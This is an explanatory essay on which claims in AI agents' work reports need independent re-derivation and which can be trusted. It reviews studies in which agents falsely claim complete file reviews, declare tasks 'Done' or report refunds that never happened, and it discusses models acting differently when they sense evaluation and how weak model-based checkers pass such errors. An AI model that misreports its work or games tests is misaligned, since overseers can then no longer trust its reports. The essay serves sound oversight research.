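# Which claims by AI agents to re-derive independently and which to trust

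## What an agent claims and what it means to re-derive it

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a code interpreter or a payment service. The model produces only text. To read a file, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, returns the result and records both in a log. When the work ends, the agent writes a report for whoever set the task. The report consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false and that someone may act on, for example by merging code or paying out money. Software that contains no AI can work out some of these claims again from scratch, but each check takes computing time and usually far more of a person's time to write. Anyone who runs agents therefore has to decide which claims to check this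 way and which to trust.

The decision matters because few people look beyond the agent's report. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them daily users of agents, and found that they rarely watched an agent at work and only skimmed the logs when they did. These developers could at least review the finished code, whereas a clerk who gets a message and a payment file has less evidence to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A reader who has only the report therefore misses most of what happened, though some of the omission is just brevity, since a report that mentioned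 every action would be as long as the log.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a retailer suspects that it overcharged some customers last year. It gives an agent access to twelve monthly order files and the price list, and asks it to prepare refunds. The agent writes a script, runs it, fills in a payment file and reports six things.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
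| (a) It read all twelve monthly files | Action | A log of file reads that the agent did not write |
| (b) The tests of its script passed | Observation | The test program's own output, or a fresh run |
| (c) The refunds total $48,317.20 | Calculation | The refund rule, applied again to the order data |
| (d) These 1,212 orders are the ones affected | Selection | The rule, applied to each order on the list |
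| (e) No others are affected | Absence | The rule, applied to every order of the year |
| (f) A rounding fault was the cause | Explanation | An experiment: correct the rounding and see whether the overcharges vanish |

How a claim can be checked depends on what kind of claim it is. A log can directly confirm that an agent took an action, because the action left an entry, but it is much weaker evidence for a claim about the outcome. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the claims in their corpus into actions (63%), outcomes (32%) and things the agent had not done (5%), and they identify outcomes as the claims readers most need to check and logs are least able to confirm. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed only text searches over the test files and no test runs. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposed format for recording agents' claims, instead classifies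 claims by their grounds and gives each type its own check: looking up the record for a measurement, replaying the reasoning for an inference, recomputing the similarity for an analogy, and fetching the source for a citation.

Claim (c) is ambiguous. It could mean that the 1,212 lines of the payment file add up to $48,317.20, which a spreadsheet can check. It could also mean that the retailer owes its customers $48,317.20, and someone will release the money on that reading. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Zhao also requires the rule for the verdict to be fixed beforehand. For (c), this means specifying which price list applies, whether refunds include sales tax, and which system's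 order data counts. Working out these details often reveals the disagreement before any software runs.

### Re-derivation and what resembles it

To re-derive a result is to work it out again without relying on the agent's word. For claim (c), a programmer at the retailer writes a short program that takes the year's orders directly from the order system, applies the retailer's refund rule to each one, adds up the refunds and compares the sum with the agent's. If the sums match, the programmer has established that this rule, applied to this data, gives $48,317.20. The program has to find the overcharged orders to compute the total, so it also tests (d) and (e) against the same data with almost no extra work.

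Such a program is a deterministic component, meaning that it contains no AI model and always gives the same output for the same input. A language model hosted by a provider can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Kadaboina lists the reasons, including small arithmetic differences when the hardware processes many requests together and updates that the provider makes without notice.

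Financial auditors have long made similar distinctions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US audit regulator's standard on audit evidence, distinguishes recalculation (checking the arithmetic), reperformance (independently repeating a procedure that the company's staff first performed) and inquiry (asking). Adding up the payment file is recalculation, and the programmer's check is closer to reperformance. Asking the agent whether it is sure is inquiry, and under the standard, inquiry of a company's own staff is never sufficient evidence by itself.

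Several cheaper checks get mistaken for re-derivation, and each of them establishes something narrower about claim (c).

If rerunning the agent's script on the same files produces $48,317.20, that rules out a figure the agent miscopied or made up. The check is worth the small effort, but it won't reveal a mistake in the script, such as deducting a discount twice, because the script will repeat the mistake on every run.

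A format check confirms that the total is a positive dollar amount with two decimal places and that every line of the payment file has an order number. A total of $84,317.20 would also pass.

When a second model does the check, a pass means that another AI system found no fault in the work or arrived at the same number. That is weaker evidence when the two models make the same mistakes, and they tend to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across models, and substantially more so among models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the mistakes of a different kind of automated judge also coincided with those of language models. In *EIO-Agents*, a specification for recording evaluations of agents, Bousetouane (2026) concludes that a panel of models can send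 a case to a human, but its verdict is never proof, even when unanimous. A second model that writes and runs its own program is a better check because the program does the arithmetic reliably, but the model may still have misread the refund rule.

Human review establishes that a person looked and saw nothing wrong. Reviewers won't add up 1,212 refunds by eye, and people are poor at noticing what a record omits or misstates. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) carefully altered some agents' logs in one place each, then had twenty annotators read both altered and clean logs. A majority of three readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. People are better at judging whether a number makes sense. The refunds in the example average $39.87, which is a lot for a rounding fault. If the fault rounds percentage discounts to the nearest whole per cent, it can overcharge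 by at most half a per cent of the undiscounted price, so the average order would have to be at least about $8,000. That does not refute (f), but a reader who knows what the shop sells will want an explanation.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) gives an example of real re-derivation. A separate Python program replays the recorded actions and reconstructs their effects, the resource totals and the final counts, without importing any of the JavaScript code that made the original decisions. The researchers fed it forged completions and altered costs to confirm that it rejects them. They acknowledge that the check is only partly independent because both programs follow the same written specification.

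### Independence and soundness

The checker is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects an agent's claim. It is independent of the agent if its errors do not tend to occur where the agent's do. Having different people write the code does not guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the project, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. On a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once.

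Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using several vendors' models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Imperfect independence was still useful, since taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

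In the retailer's case, the ambiguous specification is the refund rule. Suppose it promises a refund to anyone "charged above the advertised price", and the price changed between order and dispatch. If the agent and the programmer both use the price on the dispatch date, but the retailer meant the price on the order date, their totals will match and both will be wrong. Having someone who knows what was promised read the rule would help more here than writing a third program.

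Independent calculations can also disagree for trivial reasons. If one program rounds each refund to the cent before adding and another rounds only the total, their results over 1,212 orders could differ by as much as $6.06. Knight and Leveson knew of an earlier trial in which doing calculations in a different order had made correct programs look faulty, so they gave all their programmers a common function for comparing numbers. The retailer also has to set one rounding rule before comparing totals, or it could waste time investigating a difference that isn't an error.

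Soundness is a guarantee that a checker rejects every false claim, or all but a stated tiny fraction of them. It is stronger than a low false acceptance rate (the share of wrong claims that a checker passes), because people usually estimate that rate from a sample, and it can rise when a new kind of mistake appears. Soundness covers even mistakes that nobody has thought of, but only relative to a specification, the exact condition that the check tests. If the programmer's code is correct, it is a sound check of "this rule on this data gives this sum", but it doesn't check whether the rule or the data is right.

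Some claims cannot be soundly confirmed or refuted from the available records. Zhao proves a simple version of this, in which a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false. This applies to claim (e) if the only list of orders is one the agent compiled, because a list missing an overcharged order looks exactly like a complete one. A single further overcharged order would refute (e), but supporting it takes a record of every order, from a source that would have shown any exception.

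### Intact, correctly derived, true

A check can confirm that a record is intact, that a result follows from given inputs, or that a claim is true of the world. The first two checks are weaker, but it is easy to mistake passing one of them for proof that the claim is true.

The usual tool for checking that a file is intact is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Hashes take little compute and are very reliable, but only for detecting such changes. Dai and colleagues chained hashes over a harness's log and then made the harness write false entries, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inserting an invented sentence in 14 more. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the logs after the harness wrote them. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the official web standard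 for digital credentials such as driving licences, states that verifying a credential does not involve evaluating whether its contents are true.

Recomputation confirms that a result was derived correctly. Bousetouane's software rebuilds an evaluation record from its source data and compares the rebuilt record with the original. According to the software's specification, a match establishes that the record is well formed and follows from the data. It does not establish that the data came from a real run, or that a claim the specification marks as proven is true.

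Now take claim (c) and suppose everything goes well. The twelve files match their fingerprints. The programmer's independent calculation gives $48,317.20 to the cent. In August, however, shop staff had already refunded 90 of these orders by hand, $3,604.15 in all, through a till system that does not feed the monthly files. The retailer owes $44,713.05. The record is intact, the derivation is correct, and the claim on which someone is about to pay is false. Nobody made an arithmetic mistake, and running the calculation a third time would not help. What would help is the till record. (The gap can be wider still when the agent itself chose which files went into the calculation.)

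Claims about actions are often easier to check against what happened, because a second system may have recorded the action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a script that compares an agent's account of its steps with logs that the agent can read but cannot change. The script is meant to catch errors like one in the researchers' own deployment, where the agent reported searching the Montreal region but its tool call named Ashburn. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness, of the traffic between harness and model, and checked the ledger and the harness's log against each other in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs. For claim (a), the file server's access log could serve as the second record, though it would show only that the agent opened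 the March file, not that its script used every row.

The six claims take quite different work to re-derive. The sum in (c) needs a few lines of code and an agreed rule. Claim (e) needs a complete list of orders from a source other than the agent, and if the claim is wrong, some customers will never get their money back. Claim (f) could take an engineer several days to establish. Perhaps nobody will act on it, but someone might "fix" the rounding while the overcharging continues. Which of the six claims deserve a check, and what kind?

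## How often agents misreport their own work

Checking a claim is more useful when the claim is more likely to be wrong. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents misreport their own work. Their headline figures range from 3% to 96%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested claims like claim (a) in the refund example, that the agent read all twelve files. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's coming weeks of work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. They ran twelve models 20 times on each task,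 except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every task was feasible, since the files fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the tools worked. The prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

The researchers measured reading by using lines of text that occur in only one file of the task. They counted a file as touched if at least one such line appeared in the output of a tool call, whether the agent had opened the file, searched it or printed it in bulk. This test is generous, since one line is enough to count the whole file. A program computes the result from the tool records, so this step needs no judgement. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted the gap or left it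 out.

Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly reported a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

For every model, more than half of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Only 10% of Grok-4.6's reports on incomplete runs falsely claimed full coverage, but 66% didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Opus 5's reports always either admitted the gap or claimed a full review. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete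 reviews.

Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that report back to them. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models and 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade this. Requiring it produced more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models' reports were misleading more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models' reports were misleading nearly every time either way. One plausible reason is that the lead agent passes on what its subagents claim. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

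Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it pools tasks whose defects were not equally hard to find. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. There is much stronger evidence that finding a defect depends on reading the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines that reveal it, and 2% of the time when they had not. When a run admits a gap, the reader at least knows that someone should check the remaining files.

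### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench is deliberately difficult because simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour, so its rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday work by sampling 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions whose developers had agreed to public logging, and comparing the claims with the session records. The study counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

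The rate per claim is lower, and it is the rate people need when deciding which claims to check. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful.

To find out what goes wrong, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. These fall into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

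| Category | Share of admitted claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do files, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component caused the silence, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new fix was "deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned the previous version |

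The agents had usually done real work. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes and 225 tests had passed, but the changes were still missing from the pull request (the proposal to add them to the project).

After a user objected, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). The recorded time excludes the pauses in which users read, thought and typed. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. This is an annoyance for a programmer, but the figures cover only errors that somebody caught. An uncaught error may do far more harm, or none.

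The detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the log, guided by the four categories. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, a false acceptance rate of 13%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. About 3% of the claims FaithDetector let through were unfaithful, compared with one in five of all claims before the check. That is a large improvement for a check that is fairly cheap to run, although Yang and colleagues concede that their own annotations may share errors with the detector.

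A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640. Even if each occurred in a different session, they would affect less than 18% of sessions. The study could only pick up errors that developers noticed and complained about, which may be why this share is well below the 37% that annotators found by going through reports claim by claim. GPT-5.4 extracted and labelled the episodes, and its labels for the type of problem matched those of human experts 84% of the time.

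Tang and colleagues also found that self-reporting errors made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. A change in the mix of sessions may explain part of this growth. Command-line agents, which have more of these errors, became more common in the data, and the upward trend is not statistically significant within either command-line or editor-based sessions. The two coding studies do not independently confirm each other, because SWE-chat supplied more than a quarter of the 20,574 sessions and Yang's group found its admitted claims by starting from the larger study's annotations.

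### Claims that the task is complete

In customer service, a database can show whether the agent did what it told the customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with database records in 9,876 simulated conversations. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. False claims of success accounted for 45% of failed runs in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms. Most runs succeeded, so roughly one in ten airline or retail runs ended with such a claim. The lower telecoms rate is encouraging for independent checks because the simulated customer can check the result in those tasks, but Advani cautions that more settings of this kind would be needed to establish the cause. The rate also varied by model, from 13% to 79% of failed runs.

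In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 519 website tasks twice, once on a normal site and once with an obstacle such as a decoy record, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. They scored each run by the final state of the site's data, and the agents did worse on the altered sites. For the six agents that read pages as text, 75% of the failures that the researchers could classify ended with the agent declaring the run finished although a required change was missing. Of the runs on altered sites that these agents declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the model.

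Those percentages probably overstate how often agents misreport their work, for two reasons. The researchers chose the obstacles to cause trouble, and an agent can end a run by declaring it finished without necessarily claiming success. Still, the obstacles imitate faults that occur on real sites, and people coped with them better than the agents did. On a subset of the tasks, the obstacles lowered people's success rate at the first attempt by 10 percentage points, while the six agents lost between 18 and 28 points on the full set.

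Research write-ups are harder to score because a reader has to judge how strong a result is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents completed all the engineering for two research questions, and a log of that work would have looked fine. But the researchers who had posed the questions in their own unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

### What the laboratories report

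AI companies also measure false completion claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents on testing and risks that accompany new models. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the card Anthropic published in June 2026. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

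Fable 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench than in Anthropic's test. It misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, and 39 of those reports explicitly claimed a full review. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session that the model summarises, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent has to keep track of files it never opened, and nothing in its log points to them. If that explains the gap, a model's good record of admitting visible failures is little reason to trust its claim that it left nothing out.

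Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic.

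Most of the models in these studies already have successors, which may well do better, though improvement isn't automatic. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users who find that "a turn ends before the work is done", so models still stop early, whether or not they admit it. Laboratory figures for the newest models may also overstate their honesty at work if the models behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, by Anthropic's own measure, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

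### What the figures support

| Study | Figure | Share of what | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Incomplete file reviews | A program for the reading, a model for the report |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | Sampled coding reports | One researcher, checked by another |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | Episodes that developers objected to | A model, checked on samples |
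| Advani | 3–47% | Failed customer-service runs | The database, plus a text search of closing messages |
| Yin and colleagues | 54–85% | Runs declared finished on altered websites | The website's stored data |

The one-in-five rate per claim comes closest to estimating the probability that $48,317.20 is wrong, but it comes from coding sessions by early adopters who were happy to publish their logs. The retailer would get a better estimate by checking a random sample of its own agent's past claims. It would have to repeat this after changing models, because the rates vary so much between them. An agent's competence at a task is a poor guide to how accurately it reports its work. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated household tasks and found two that each achieved the required state in about 40% of episodes. One of them both achieved it and ended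 with a correct report in 37% of episodes. The other did so in only 17%, often because it ran out of steps without reporting.

An overclaim doesn't prove that the work is bad. The OverclaimBench runs that falsely claimed a full review still reported 42% of the planted defects, and the agent that miscounted the to-do files had created the new ones correctly. Full coverage doesn't guarantee good work either, since the runs that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects. A false claim about coverage mainly shows that the report is poor evidence, which is a reason to check the result itself if anything depends on it.

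### Which claims fail most, and which a log can settle

Claims about outcomes seem to fail much more often than claims about actions. Most of the claims in the coding reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study were about actions. But of the admitted errors that Yang and colleagues analysed, only 3.8% misreported an action, while 69.3% overstated success. Some of this difference must come from selection, since users notice a broken feature sooner than a wrong account of the steps the agent took.

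OverclaimBench is only an apparent counterexample. Reading a file is an action, but the claim that failed was that the agent had read *every* file. The largest group of admitted errors in the coding sessions, 32%, was similar. In these, the agent claimed that something was complete or entirely fixed when an identifiable part was missing. Words such as "all", "every" and "no others" are therefore a useful warning sign, and in the refund example they point to (a) and (e).

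A log can settle some claims at once. If it has no entry for the August file, (a) is false. If every file appears, the claim is only partly confirmed, since in 18% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. A log can also show whether a command ran, which software version a health check examined, and which repository received a change. Comparing the agents' claims with these records would have exposed the "Done" and "deployed and healthy" errors.

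For (b), the log has to contain the complete output. One agent in the coding sessions filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". A later check found an error, and the filtered line had shown only that the checker had run.

Logs help less with claims about how something will behave. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. To settle such a claim, someone has to run the software under the conditions the claim covers, and (f) also needs an experiment.

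A log can even support a false claim. In one of the browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order again. Its log would show a request followed by a success code, as it would for a real return. If the retailer's agent later reports that it has paid the refunds, its log will contain whatever response the payment service sent back, so the retailer should instead check the payment provider's list of completed transfers.

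## How far a model's check of its own answer can be relied on

The easiest way to check an agent's report is to ask the agent or another model whether the report is right. The request takes a sentence to write, whereas a program that recalculates the refunds needs a programmer and an agreed rule. A model will also give a verdict on any claim, including those that no log or database can settle. How far the verdict can be relied on depends mainly on how often the checker passes wrong claims.

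### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be right before anyone checks it, and the checker passes 95% of right claims. Out of 1,000 such claims, 900 are right, and the checker passes 855 of those. If it also passes half of the 100 wrong claims, then 855 of the 905 claims it passes are right, so a passed claim is 94.5% likely to be right. If it passes only 1% of the wrong claims, then 855 of the 856 claims it passes are right, or 99.9%.

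This is an application of Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right before the check, *a* the share of right claims that the checker accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. Then:

P(right, given a pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is right by *a*/*f*. The odds here start at 9 to 1. A pass from the lenient checker raises them to about 17 to 1, and a pass from the strict one raises them to 855 to 1.

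The false acceptance rate, *f*, therefore matters most, because it can fall by a factor of 50 or more, while *a* is already near its ceiling. Even if the strict checker accepted only 70% of right claims, the claims it passed would still be 99.8% likely to be right. Of every 1,000 claims checked, it would also reject 270 that were right. Somebody would have to look into those, but that is usually less of a problem than paying out on a wrong total.

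A checker can have high overall accuracy even if its approval is uninformative. A checker that approved everything would be correct about 90% of these claims, but its approval would leave each claim exactly as likely to be right as before.

### Models that check their own answers

Separate studies by Huang and colleagues and by Stechly and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 found that language models struggled to check their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026). Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often reconsider a step.

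*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, New York University, 2025) examined what this changed by testing 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and competition mathematics to science and general knowledge. The models solved the problems, then judged their own and other models' solutions. The researchers scored each pairing of solver and checker by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the lenient checker has a gain of 4.5 percentage points and the strict one 9.9, out of a possible 10. The gain is also the largest improvement possible from having the solver try again until the checker accepts. When the researchers ran that procedure on 144 pairings, with up to ten attempts per problem, the measured improvements closely followed the predicted ones.

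Models gained least from checking their own answers. The more accurate models gained no more from it than the others did, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning models in the study, gained very little from self-verification.

Lu and colleagues suspected that these reasoning models had already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since "wait" need not lead to a real check, but the difference is very large. So reasoning models probably benefit from self-verification, but their first answer already reflects it, and asking "are you sure?" afterwards adds little.

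Samanta and colleagues measured how often eight open models misjudged their own answers to six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When a model judged its answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step, reasoned again from there and judged the new answer. Across all these judgements, the models accepted 24.3% of wrong answers and rejected 25.1% of correct ones. With each further round, they became less able to recognise the correct answers still being checked.

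Self-correction fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At these rates, it improves accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the model's initial answers are right. If 900 of 1,000 claims were right, for example, the model would fix about 11 and spoil about 35. The rates would surely differ for a more accurate model, so the exact threshold means little, but the calculation shows how self-correction can do harm even when the model catches most of its errors.

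The models had more trouble finding their wrong answers than correcting them, and they did much better when the researchers used the answer key to tell them which answers were wrong. Hiding a model's answer from it also helped slightly. When the models wrote questions about the facts and calculations behind an answer, then answered those questions without seeing the original, they caught 59% of wrong answers instead of 55%, with no more false alarms.

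These were small and medium-sized models answering questions with known answers, but there is similar evidence about agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports, based on its authors' other work, that frontier models succeed at tasks more often than they used to but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded.

### Models that check another model's work

In Lu and colleagues' tests, a checker from the same model family as the solver did slightly better than a model checking its own answer, and a checker from a different family did best. The more similar the two models' solutions were in wording and content, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own.

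Checkers helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where a mistake can show up as a broken rule. They helped least with factual questions, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it in an answer it didn't write either.

*Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), is the best source for false acceptance rates on difficult work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, meaning that each was false, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier error.

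Pandit and colleagues gave the same steps to 29 AI checkers. Both weak and strong general-purpose models accepted most of the correct steps, but they differed on the wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 56% and GPT-4.1 accepted 86%. In a typical miss, Gemini wrote that an equation held in general but had proved it for only one value, and a medium-sized open model approved the step without mentioning the gap.

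The table applies Bayes' rule to these rates and to the self-verification rates from Samanta and colleagues, assuming a claim is 90% likely to be right before the check.

| Checker | Accepts right | Accepts wrong | Chance the claim is right after a pass | Chance it is right after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, on proof steps | 94.4% | 21.3% | 97.6% | 39% |
| Eight open models, on their own answers | 74.9% | 24.3% | 96.5% | 75% |
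| Claude Sonnet 4, on proof steps | 97.5% | 56.3% | 94.0% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, on proof steps | 98.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 53% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1's approval is almost no evidence here that an answer is right. The self-checking models' approval looks fairly reliable, but they achieve this by rejecting so many right answers that three out of four rejected claims would be right.

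GPT-5 did better on whole solutions, rejecting 94% of those that contained an error. But a rejection counted as correct even if GPT-5 objected to a step that was right. When asked to name the first wrong step, it did so correctly for only 63% of the flawed solutions. Anyone who sends work back because a model rejected it should therefore check the model's objection first.

Letting a checker think for longer helped. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines catching errors with accepting correct steps, the open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from lowest to highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made no real difference. Pandit and colleagues think this is because checking a proof requires following its steps in order, and repeated quick readings can't replace doing that carefully.

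Newer models would presumably catch more of these errors, but they would also be checking better agents, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Variation in Verification*, in which 15 models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong ones more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, so the result read like a correct solution.

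When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was little better as a checker than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. An agent upgrade can therefore reduce the number of wrong claims but raise the checker's false acceptance rate. The retailer would probably still benefit from the upgrade, but it shouldn't assume that the rate it measured for its checker last year still holds.

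The difficulty of a problem had little consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught, but they rejected more correct answers on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were checking. In 39% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker made a mistake in its own solution.

### Why a second model may share the first one's mistakes

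When a model checks its answer by, in effect, solving the problem again, it will accept a wrong answer if it repeats the original mistake, because the two answers will match.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If two checkers each pass 10% of wrong claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong claims will get past both. But if the same 10% are plausible enough to fool both checkers, and each catches the rest, the pair will still pass 10%. This can happen without either checker copying the other, and testing them one at a time would not reveal it.

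In Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Language models can also fail together because their developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes build one model from another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. In one public collection of test results, two Llama models, one built on the other's technology, agreed on 97% of such questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 agreed on 99.87%, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. These two models both got about 22% of the test's questions wrong. Characteristics such as accuracy and developer explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement, so a buyer can't reliably predict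 from such characteristics which models will make the same mistakes.

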